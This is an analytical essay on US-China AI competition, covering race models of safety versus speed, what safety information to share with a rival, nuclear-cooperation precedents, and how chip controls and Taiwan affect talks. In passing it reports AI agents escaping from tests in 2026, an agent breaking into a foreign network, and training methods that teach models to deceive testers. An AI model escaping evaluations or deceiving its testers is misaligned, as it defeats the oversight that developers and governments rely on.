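Complete ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know whether cutting corners would help it. The United States and China know more than that about each other, because their companies publish test scores and anyone can download many Chinese models. But both sides keep their unreleased models secret, so their situation is probably somewhere between the last two columns.

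In the last two columns, openness about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in two cases, makes it safer in one, and has no effect in one. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, but a weak team usually wins only when its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are known, two strong teams also cut corners if their capabilities are close. According to the paper's summary, information increases the danger, but the results include an exception in the third row, where enmity is low and capability counts for less.

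### When luck helps to choose the winner

The higher score always wins in this model, which makes even a tiny lead decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but add luck. If one state's score is higher than the other's by *k*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)).

*m* stands for the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6 and 98 percent if *m* is 20.

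More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to raise a state's chance of winning. Openness about capabilities leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners to win if they learn they are close. Openness is safer when luck matters a lot, because cutting corners then gains states little, but secrecy can be safer in a highly decisive race.

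In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, openness becomes the more dangerous condition when *m* rises above 6. Openness may still add little risk. If the higher score always wins, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 percent at these values, whether or not each state knows the other's capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with Cold War cases. In October 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. A credible account of the Soviet programme might have prevented some of this rush. In the satellite race, credible information had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite,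 also in October 1957, proved publicly that the two countries were close. The United States then sped up its own satellite programme and launched one four months later.

These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Khrushchev's boast and Sputnik came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to say how much of the American reaction came from secrecy and how much from open proof. In both cases, the danger was mostly an arms build-up rather than a technical accident.

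The atomic bomb is a better example of a race becoming more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, scientists were still publishing important results, and their estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the Americans were working in secret, spending heavily, and able to forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb. Fear of a German bomb drove much of the effort. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

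AI has probably become more decisive since 2013, because developers can now predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more computing power. But new methods still surprise them, and nobody has measured *m* for this race.

Both papers first assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. But agents from both American and Chinese companies escaped from tests in 2026, when neither country had won the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state takes less care when it gets only part of the benefit.

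### Evidence that the danger is real

Learning how dangerous AI is differs from learning how capable a rival is. The 2013 model doesn't deal with it because the value of a disaster is always 0, but a small extension does. Suppose the laggard values a disaster at −*w*. Comparing the laggard's two choices as before gives

*s* = Δ(1 + *w*)/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4 if *w* is 1, and to complete safety if *w* is 4.

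Here, the leader can take precautions without giving up its lead only if the laggard would rather lose the race than risk a disaster. If the United States is ahead, it therefore has a selfish reason to show Beijing convincing evidence of danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find something similar. In their model, the expected safety of the race never falls, and may rise, when states consider a disaster to be worse.

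The extension also supports Sheehan's worry that leaders who can't see a rival's precautions will assume the worst. Suppose *w* is really 1 but the leader thinks it is 0. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2 when it could have chosen 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent instead of 60.

However, evidence that AI is dangerous can also be evidence that it is powerful. In their model of a pause, Roussel and colleagues find that rivals are more inclined to race when they are certain superintelligence is possible. Moderate uncertainty leaves more room for a pause, because neither side is sure it could win a race. A briefing about an agent that broke into a foreign network would warn Beijing about losing control of AI, but it would also describe a useful weapon. Mythos may have had both effects on Chinese officials.

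In all these models, each unit of safety reduces performance by a full unit, so they exaggerate the conflict between safety and speed for precautions that reduce performance very little, such as testing AI systems for bioweapons risks.

### Why a rival might not believe it

A leader can choose more safety only if it believes that the laggard fears a disaster, which gives the laggard a reason to fake that fear. In the example above, a leader who thinks the laggard's *w* is 1 chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the laggard's *w* is really 0, it can win with a safety level just under 0.2. Winning this way is worth about 0.2 to the laggard, which gets nothing if the leader wins.

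*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. It can be believable when both sides want the same result, as when two drivers agree which will go first. But when one side could gain by lying, the other has good reason to ignore it. If nothing supports them, Chinese officials' statements that they take AI risk seriously are cheap talk, and so are American statements that the United States won't use AI to dominate China.

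A *costly signal* is more convincing because it requires a sacrifice that a dishonest government would be unwilling to make. For example, a country that mobilizes troops in a crisis makes a real sacrifice, which shows that it cares about the outcome. Mobilizing also leaves the country better prepared to fight, so it changes the country's own incentives as well as informing its rival.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this idea to the fear that the United States would use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They doubt that AI will necessarily make this possible, but if a rival believed it would, the rival might attack before the United States had such AI. The United States could try to reassure the rival by *tying its hands*, which means making a commitment that would be very damaging to break but harmless to keep. A public promise does this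 if voters or allies would punish the government for breaking it.

The punishment for breaking a promise may be too small. American voters might not object if a president broke a promise to an adversary and the country seemed to gain from it. Powerful AI would also increase the gain from breaking one. A penalty worth 20 would deter a government that stood to gain 10 today, but not one that could gain 1,000 after a breakthrough. An aggressive government could therefore make a promise now and break it after the breakthrough. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

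They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which a government's intentions change, as they did when Trump replaced Biden and rescinded Biden's 2023 order on AI.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful if the rival is uncertain about what AI will make possible or what the United States wants. A rival that is unsure whether to expect American domination needs less reassurance to hold back from war. Washington could also try to make the threat difficult or impossible to carry out, but the most effective ways to do this may depend on technology that does not yet exist.

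Governments can support a claim about AI risk more easily than a promise about future power. A developer that delays a model after a failed test loses money, so the delay is better evidence of concern than a speech. Some claims don't need this kind of evidence because the rival can test them directly. If American researchers find that a common training method teaches models to deceive their testers, Chinese researchers can repeat the experiment on their own models.

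### What safety research gives away

Telling a rival how to make AI safer may also help it build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates four areas of research by four risks of working together. Joint work could advance AI capabilities in general or help a rival catch up. It could also reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's infrastructure, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

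| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as safety standards and reporting procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
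| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols rank as the safest area for cooperation because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Verification is also relatively safe. A method for confirming how much computing power a developer used, for example, doesn't improve anyone's model. But inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, and a government that helped design a verification tool could hide a back door in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the tool's code and paying people to find flaws.

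Evaluations are harder to share because testers look for ways to get the best performance from a model, and a rival could use the same methods to improve its own models. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions. Good tests of cyber or biological abilities may also require expert knowledge that a government wants to keep secret.

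These ratings are judgements, and the researchers did not try to estimate how much cooperation would help in each area. Protocols may look safe partly because sharing them gives a rival little new information. Even so, the ratings are a reason for caution about the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects, because evaluations are one of the two riskier areas. Knight and Singer's rule, under which the two governments would compare methods but keep the details to themselves, would reduce the risk.

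RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives more examples of safety methods with other uses. Developers can use human ratings of a model's answers to train it to respect freedom and equality or to repeat Communist Party ideology. They can also use tests of hacking skills to train models to hack better. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to developers short of advanced chips.

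A government may also use AI in more dangerous settings if the AI is safer, much as Chinese officials fear that making collisions less harmful would encourage more American patrols. Sheehan's rough test, which compares how much a method improves a model's safety with how much it improves its capabilities, does not account for this effect.

Helping a laggard catch up could be dangerous in itself. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s model, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so leaked know-how could remove its reason to wait. *The IAEA Solution* describes a case where sharing discoveries helps because the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology, but advocates of a simple exchange want to avoid such bargaining.

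Chinese researchers would probably discover most American safety methods on their own eventually. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. That is a reason to protect methods that make models much more capable, but a weak reason to withhold a method that mainly prevents accidents, since an accident could happen before Chinese researchers discover the method.

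RAND prefers exchanges about managing risk and reporting incidents, where leaks would matter less. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations required in some form as of January 2025.

### Locks for warheads and guards for plutonium

The United States faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Its engineers had developed *permissive action links*, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without authorization. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December, a senior Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks at a public arms control conference in Michigan so that the Soviet Union would learn about them.

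American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear warheads because a rogue Soviet officer with a working warhead would have endangered Americans. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about weapons. The Soviet Union later used its own locks, though it is unclear how much they owed to the American disclosure.

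The locks didn't make a warhead more powerful, which makes them easier to share than many AI safety methods. But RAND reports that American officials decided against sharing the technology with Pakistan because better control might have encouraged Pakistan to keep its weapons ready for use. RAND also thinks that earlier contacts between American and Soviet experts made sharing easier, and that a lack of such contacts made it harder with China and Pakistan.

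American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together much more closely in the 1990s. The collapse of the Soviet Union left Russia with huge stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, little money to secure them and guards who often went unpaid. The directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories visited Russia's secret weapons centres in February 1992. From 1994, the two countries' laboratories worked together to improve fences, radiation detectors and records of nuclear material, largely with American money.

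American and Soviet scientists had already worked together in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out methods for checking limits on testing. Later joint work to secure Russian nuclear material lasted about two decades, until Russia ended most of it after the conflict over Ukraine began in 2014. No terrorist group is known to have obtained enough of this material for a bomb, but that doesn't show how much the programmes helped.

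China is a less encouraging case. American and Chinese laboratories began a similar exchange in the mid-1990s and, in Beijing in 1998, demonstrated ways to guard and track nuclear material. A year later, a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchange ended. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos for much of this period, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the United States was far ahead and China was eager to learn. That made safety cooperation easier for Americans to justify than it is now, when China is only months behind in AI.

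Contacts did resume. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, and Stanford University worked with Chinese experts on nuclear terrorism and related dangers from 2014 to 2020, as *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes. But rivalry has since derailed the official work, according to NTI (2026), an American nuclear security organization. NTI still helped hold unofficial talks at the centre in July 2026.

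The Russian programmes had two advantages that AI talks lack. Guarding plutonium doesn't help anyone build a better bomb, and Russia needed American money. The Chinese exchange shows that suspicion of theft can end cooperation even on a subject both countries consider useful. American and Chinese officials should therefore agree in advance which AI secrets are off limits, so that one accusation is less likely to end the talks.

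### What to tell a rival

Reproducible evidence of danger is the most promising thing to share, because a rival can check it without trusting the country that sent it. Such evidence can make a country that is behind less willing to take risks. It is most useful when it shows how a model failed without showing how to build a stronger one. Procedures for testing models and handling accidents are also fairly safe to share, but they will mainly help with precautions that demand so little that a government would want them anyway.

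The effect of sharing information about who is ahead is harder to judge. American analysts have estimated that China is about six to eight months behind. Whether that gap is wide or narrow depends on how much time a country could gain by dropping precautions. If Washington wrongly believed that Beijing was about to overtake it, credible evidence to the contrary could prevent a rush like the one over Soviet missiles. But evidence that the two countries were level could set off such a rush. The governments have little need to discuss the subject in talks, since published test results already give them a rough picture of who is ahead.

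The details most likely to increase the danger if shared are test questions about weapons, techniques for drawing out a model's hidden abilities, and early results that make superintelligence look close. They could help the rival build stronger AI or convince its government that a rush to build superintelligence would succeed.

If China catches up, evidence of danger will have to be more persuasive to have the same effect. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can maintain a safety of 0.4 if the laggard's *w* is 1. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, *w* has to rise to 3 for the leader to maintain that level.

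## Can the talks be kept apart from the contest over chips and Taiwan?

Officials can exchange evidence about AI risk only while they are meeting, and a dispute over another issue can stop the meetings. The most likely disputes between the United States and China are over American chip controls and Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. China broke off other talks with Washington over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024. But in November 2026, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport two days after Washington announced a severe new chip rule.

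President Nixon was known for linkage, or tying progress on one issue to concessions on another. He explained his view in a February 1969 letter to senior officials, printed in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. He thought real cooperation in one place could not last long alongside confrontation in another, though he did not want "artificial linkages" between details of separate negotiations.

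Talks can therefore stop for two reasons. A government may withhold them to try to win a concession, or relations may become so bad that officials no longer want to meet or no longer dare to. A concession can restart talks in the first case, but in the second they may not resume until the leaders decide they should.

### When Beijing stopped talking

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. On 5 August, China listed eight responses in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled calls between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings under the 1998 agreement on safety at sea. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on illegal migrants, criminal cases, cross-border crime and drugs.

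Chinese forces were firing missiles and exercising in six zones off Taiwan's coasts at the time, according to OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022). Beijing cancelled its meetings on avoiding military accidents in a week when an accident was unusually likely.

The climate talks are the more worrying precedent for AI because they were suspended even though climate change threatens both countries. Advocates of AI talks expect those talks to last because the dangers of AI also threaten both. The two governments resumed the climate talks after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, but they did not resume military talks or cooperation on drugs until the Woodside meeting a year later.

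Pelosi could not undo her visit, so Beijing was probably trying to prevent another. It may have partly succeeded. In April 2023 the next House speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of Taipei. But the missiles probably influenced that choice more than the cancelled meetings did.

China's second suspension concerned nuclear weapons. The two governments had held arms control consultations in November 2023, and Washington wanted another round. On 17 July 2024, spokesman Lin Jian said China would hold off because American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the political atmosphere (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages that Washington had approved since the consultations, worth just over $1 billion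 in total. The State Department replied that linking arms control to the sales made an arms race more likely.

The arms sales may not have been the only reason China suspended the nuclear talks. Kulacki (2024) argues in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why* that both sides left the November meeting disappointed. The Americans had wanted to learn more about China's nuclear forces, while the Chinese had hoped for a sign that Washington might stop treating China as a strategic competitor. He also mentions American limits on Chinese access to technology. A Chinese expert who had attended unofficial nuclear talks for years told Kulacki's organization that he had "lost heart".

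China also had less to lose from the suspension. It had about 500 nuclear warheads at the time, against 3,708 in the American stockpile, according to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024). More openness about its smaller force would mainly have helped the Americans.

The suspension did not spread to other subjects. In September 2024 the regional commanders held a call of the kind Beijing had cancelled two years earlier. In late October Washington approved another arms package for Taiwan, worth nearly $2 billion. Three weeks later, in Lima, Xi joined Biden in the pledge that humans, not AI, would control decisions to use nuclear weapons, even though Beijing, because of Taiwan, was still refusing to discuss its nuclear forces.

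Washington suspends contacts too. In February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the Chinese balloon.

### Two summits that survived

The Moscow summit of May 1972 went ahead despite a much worse quarrel. North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union armed, invaded the South on 30 March. The Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018) recounts that in April American bombers struck around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong and accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships. On 8 May, two weeks before the summit, Nixon announced that the United States was mining North Vietnam's harbours. Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, writes that the bombing and mining threatened everything his private channel to Moscow was meant to build.

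Nixon had told Kissinger that he meant to cancel the summit himself unless the situation improved. His treasury secretary, John Connally, persuaded him to leave that decision to Moscow. Brezhnev overruled colleagues who wanted to call it off, and Nixon arrived on 22 May. The two countries signed the ABM Treaty, the interim agreement on missiles and the agreement on incidents at sea.

Moscow had good reasons to put up with the bombing. It wanted more trade and limits on missile defence. Nixon had also visited Beijing in February, and a State Department history describes how he used better relations with China to put pressure on the Soviet Union. Cancelling the summit might have pushed the Soviet Union's two main rivals closer together. Nixon insisted on linkage as a principle, but the summit went ahead because Brezhnev did not apply it to the bombing.

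The Shenzhen meeting of 2026 followed a similar provocation. On 16 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule restricting *remote access*, in which Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in foreign data centres instead of buying them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. TechCrunch estimates that this limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With some exceptions, the rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

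The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Two days earlier, China's Commerce Ministry had asked for consultation and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese readout mentioned chips.

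In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia García Herrero attributes Xi's restraint to Beijing's view that Trump is its best hope of preventing further controls, because others in his administration are pushing for them. The rule also left room for negotiation. BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Much of the rule's effect will therefore come after the Miami summit.

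These two summits are weak evidence about the AI talks. In both cases the host government had the grievance, and its leader would have had to give up a prestigious visit to protest. The talks that Beijing stopped in 2022 and 2024 were mostly between officials, so Beijing gave up much less by stopping them. The AI session planned for 27 November 2026 would have been a fairer test than the leaders' meeting, but no public report shows whether it took place.

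The Shenzhen meeting also provides little evidence about whether the talks can be kept apart from the dispute over Taiwan. Pravda.ru's *Trump and Xi Meet at APEC Over New U.S. Rules* reports that a $14 billion arms package for the island was on hold before the meeting. The Russian site is not a reliable source, but if the report is right, Beijing had the chip rule to complain about but no large new arms sale. Better evidence comes from December 2025, when Washington approved about $11 billion in arms for Taiwan. Beijing responded with military exercises and sanctions on American defence companies, but it still received Trump the following May, also for a summit.

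Beijing has publicly stopped official talks at least twice because of Taiwan, but it is not known to have stopped any because of chips alone. On the day Lin announced the suspension of nuclear talks, he also condemned American pressure on Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chip sales to China, but he did not threaten to stop any talks because of it. Taiwan is a matter of sovereignty, which Beijing says it will not bargain over, while in the chip dispute it can bargain with exports that American industry needs.

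### Whether controls bring Beijing to the table

Americans disagree about how chip controls affect China's willingness to talk. Domino Theory, an online magazine, set out the main positions after the May 2026 Beijing summit. McGuire wants tighter controls alongside the talks, as part of his plan to widen the American lead. Bessent said he did not think the two sides would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead.

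Anthropic also favours tighter controls, but for a different reason. In a policy memo that month, it argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and both governments would hesitate to regulate. On this view, a lead gives Americans time to be careful even without an agreement with Beijing.

Triolo replied that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety cooperation would survive the diplomatic consequences of tighter restrictions. He expected technical talks to become harder if Washington publicly attributed Chinese progress to theft and loopholes. Mallaby called the controls "an act of aggression".

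Both sides can cite events from 2023–2026. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* dates the three large rounds of export controls under Biden to October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Trump's record on them is more mixed.

| Date | American controls | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Tighter: second round of Biden's chip rules | Presidents agree at Woodside on the need for talks |
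| May 2024 | Earlier rounds still in force | Officials meet in Geneva |
| November–December 2024 | Tighter: third round, about two weeks after Lima | Nuclear pledge in Lima |
| September 2025 | Tighter: restrictions extended to companies that blacklisted firms own | None |
| November 2025 | Easier: that extension suspended for a year | None |
| January 2026 | Easier: limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip approved | None |
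| May–June 2026 | Tighter after the summit: a move against chip "loopholes", and limits on foreign access to Mythos | Beijing announces a dialogue after the May summit |
| September 2026 | Most controls still in force | First round; presidents agree on the incident channel |
| November 2026 | Tighter: remote-access rule | Shenzhen meeting; officials' session unconfirmed |

Beijing does not refuse all contact when controls tighten, since the meetings at Woodside and Shenzhen both followed new restrictions. But controls might make Chinese officials less willing to say anything useful in meetings. In Geneva they spent part of the single day of talks protesting the controls, and nobody outside the room can tell what they would have discussed otherwise.

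Any of several things could have been enough to bring the two governments back to talks in 2026. The return followed two concessions, which seems to support those who would loosen controls. But Mythos also appeared that spring, Chinese officials had begun to worry about American cyber tools, and Trump wanted a successful visit to Beijing.

McGuire's side can answer that Beijing came back to the talks while most of the controls were still in force. That shows China will talk under pressure, but his plan also needs China to accept limits. No round of controls has led China to accept a limit on its AI, and Beijing had little wish to automate a nuclear launch anyway when it made the Lima pledge. Xi's warmth in Shenzhen may have been a response to pressure, but if García Herrero is right, he was trying to stop new controls rather than preparing to accept limits.

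To separate these explanations, researchers would need a case in which controls changed and little else did, and the record contains none. Summits are also planned months ahead, so their dates are weak evidence of how either side reacted to a rule issued the same week.

Export controls may also change what Beijing could offer in the talks. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, tracked how often developers copied open AI projects, usually to modify them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was greatest around export controls that directly restricted computing power.

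This is a correlation, and Chinese open models were also spreading quickly in those years for other reasons. But the explanation is plausible, because a company that might lose access to foreign chips and models has reason to prefer software it can run and change itself. If the explanation is right, chip controls have made open models more valuable to China, so Beijing would lose more by restricting the most dangerous ones.

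### Chips for safety

If Beijing wants chips and Washington wants safeguards, the United States could ease its chip controls in exchange for China's promise of stronger safety measures. Singer calls this "chips for safety" and says Washington should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He gives little argument for this view, but others have given several.

China could use the chips immediately, while Americans might be unable to check its promises. Anthropic also worries that more chips could help China close the gap, because it expects a rush to follow. Gan's model suggests that giving China the chips could make later limits harder to enforce.

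Offering concessions in exchange for safety precautions could also encourage China to delay taking them. China probably benefits from testing whether an AI model could help someone make bioweapons, even if the United States offers nothing in return. If the United States makes a concession to get that test, China has a reason to delay its next precaution until it is offered another concession.

Washington could limit its losses from a broken deal by delivering chips in instalments. Suppose it agreed to sell China 120,000 chips. If all of them arrived at the start and Beijing then broke its promise, China would keep all 120,000. If 10,000 arrived each month and Washington took three months to discover the breach, China would receive at most 30,000 after the breach. Renting out computing power would be safer still, because the owner can cut it off the same day, although the customer would keep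 any model it had already trained. The November rule restricts this kind of access, so Washington is moving away from the concession it could most easily withdraw.

Mallaby proposed trading the controls for a safety pact, but Beijing may now concede little in return for the chips Washington is willing to sell. According to The Straits Times, Bessent told CNBC in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. Trump suggested that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. An offer of older chips seems unlikely to persuade Beijing to hold back its strongest models.

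Beijing would also have to believe that the relief would last. When the two countries settled their trade war in 2025, they reached an understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. American officials have complained that the minerals arrive too slowly, and Chinese officials say the November rule violates what the presidents agreed. Compliance with a promise about AI safety would be harder to measure than mineral shipments.

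That understanding also undermines the claim that American chip controls are purely a matter of security and therefore not negotiable. In September 2025 Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in cars and weapons. Three weeks later, Bessent confirmed that Washington had agreed to suspend the new rule in exchange for a pause in the Chinese controls, according to Telegraph India's *Trump and Xi announce pause on rare earth controls*. The suspension was to last until 10 November 2026 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

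Beijing has already won some relief from export controls by using minerals, rather than AI safety, as leverage. This may help protect the talks, because China has less need to threaten to cancel meetings about testing models if it can disrupt American factories instead.

### What the talks lose by leaving chips out

MacCarthy and Schonander would leave export controls to other channels, which would keep the AI talks from becoming a repeat of Geneva. But officials who can't discuss the main dispute have little to offer each other. They can exchange testing methods and perhaps warnings. If one side already has better methods, even exchanging them may seem one-sided.

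In the 2023 nuclear consultations, the Americans wanted to discuss transparency, the Chinese wanted a different relationship, and the talks ended after one meeting. A narrow agenda can work, since the American and Soviet navies kept up their annual reviews after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. But both navies had ships at risk and wanted fewer collisions. Talks seem to survive disputes when each side would lose something if they ended, and narrowing the agenda helps only if it still covers enough that each side wants.

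Political support may be harder to keep. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that the party was signalling a push for stricter chip controls. A president who defends quiet technical talks can point to few results. Officials in Beijing would have to explain why they were helping Americans with safety while Washington restricted Chinese companies.

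The chip dispute is also getting harder to separate from AI safety. In July 2026, MacCarthy described how the restrictions had spread from chips to models. American officials were deciding who could use the most capable American models, and two House committees were investigating the security risks of Chinese ones. Chinese authorities had told users to remove Anthropic's models, citing security flaws.

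This gives engineers a reason to keep quiet in the talks. If a Chinese delegation described a weakness in a Chinese model, members of Congress could use the admission to argue for a ban. American companies would face the same risk in China. The two governments could agree not to use information from the talks in trade decisions, but neither could easily prove that it had kept the agreement.

MacCarthy proposes a trade that leaves out chips. An independent body would set tests for cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control, and auditors would apply them to every model, including open Chinese ones. Websites that distribute models would carry only those that passed. China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. Chinese developers could then stay in the American market, where, by one analyst's count, Chinese open models account for over a third of business use on OpenRouter,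 a service that offers access to many models.

This is still linkage, but here the concession for a product depends on that product's safety. The tests would also produce a result that both sides could see, unlike a general promise to be careful. But protectionists could keep raising the standard until no Chinese model passed. Beijing already suspects Washington of using safety in this way, so Chinese experts would probably have to help write the tests.

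### One team for chips, trade and AI

Putting the AI talks under the Treasury makes them harder to keep apart from the contest over chips. BIS described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Bessent had publicly criticized the Commerce Department for delays, and Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that he pushed the rule through.

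Bessent therefore leads the AI dialogue and negotiates the trade truce, and he helped write the rule that angered Beijing. The leaders of the American delegation in Geneva could say they had no authority over chips, but Bessent can't say that to He Lifeng. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement on human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition", then said in the same interview that the United States was cutting off China's remote access to chips.

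The arrangement also has advantages. A negotiator with influence over the chip rules can avoid issuing a new one just before a meeting, or at least warn the other side. In November, though, Bessent's department did the opposite of what Xiao Qian had advised. He Lifeng also has to keep meeting Bessent because China wants lower tariffs, and walking out of the AI talks might damage negotiations that matter more to Beijing.

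Joining the AI talks to the trade talks protects the AI talks only if it makes both governments careful enough to offset the added risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 10 percent chance of a quarrel that ends the AI talks and, independently, a 20 percent chance of one that ends the trade talks. If the talks are kept apart, the AI talks have a 90 percent chance of surviving the year. If either quarrel would end both, that chance falls to 72 percent. Joining them therefore helps only if the fear of losing both cuts the combined risk from 28 percent to less than 10.

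The incident channel needs this protection less than the dialogue does, since a duty officer has no concessions to trade. The two governments could run it from a separate office and state in writing that it stays open when other talks stop. When Beijing cancelled three kinds of military talks in 2022, it did not mention the Defense Telephone Link, so the line stayed in place. But the Chinese side did not take the call that Austin requested six months later.
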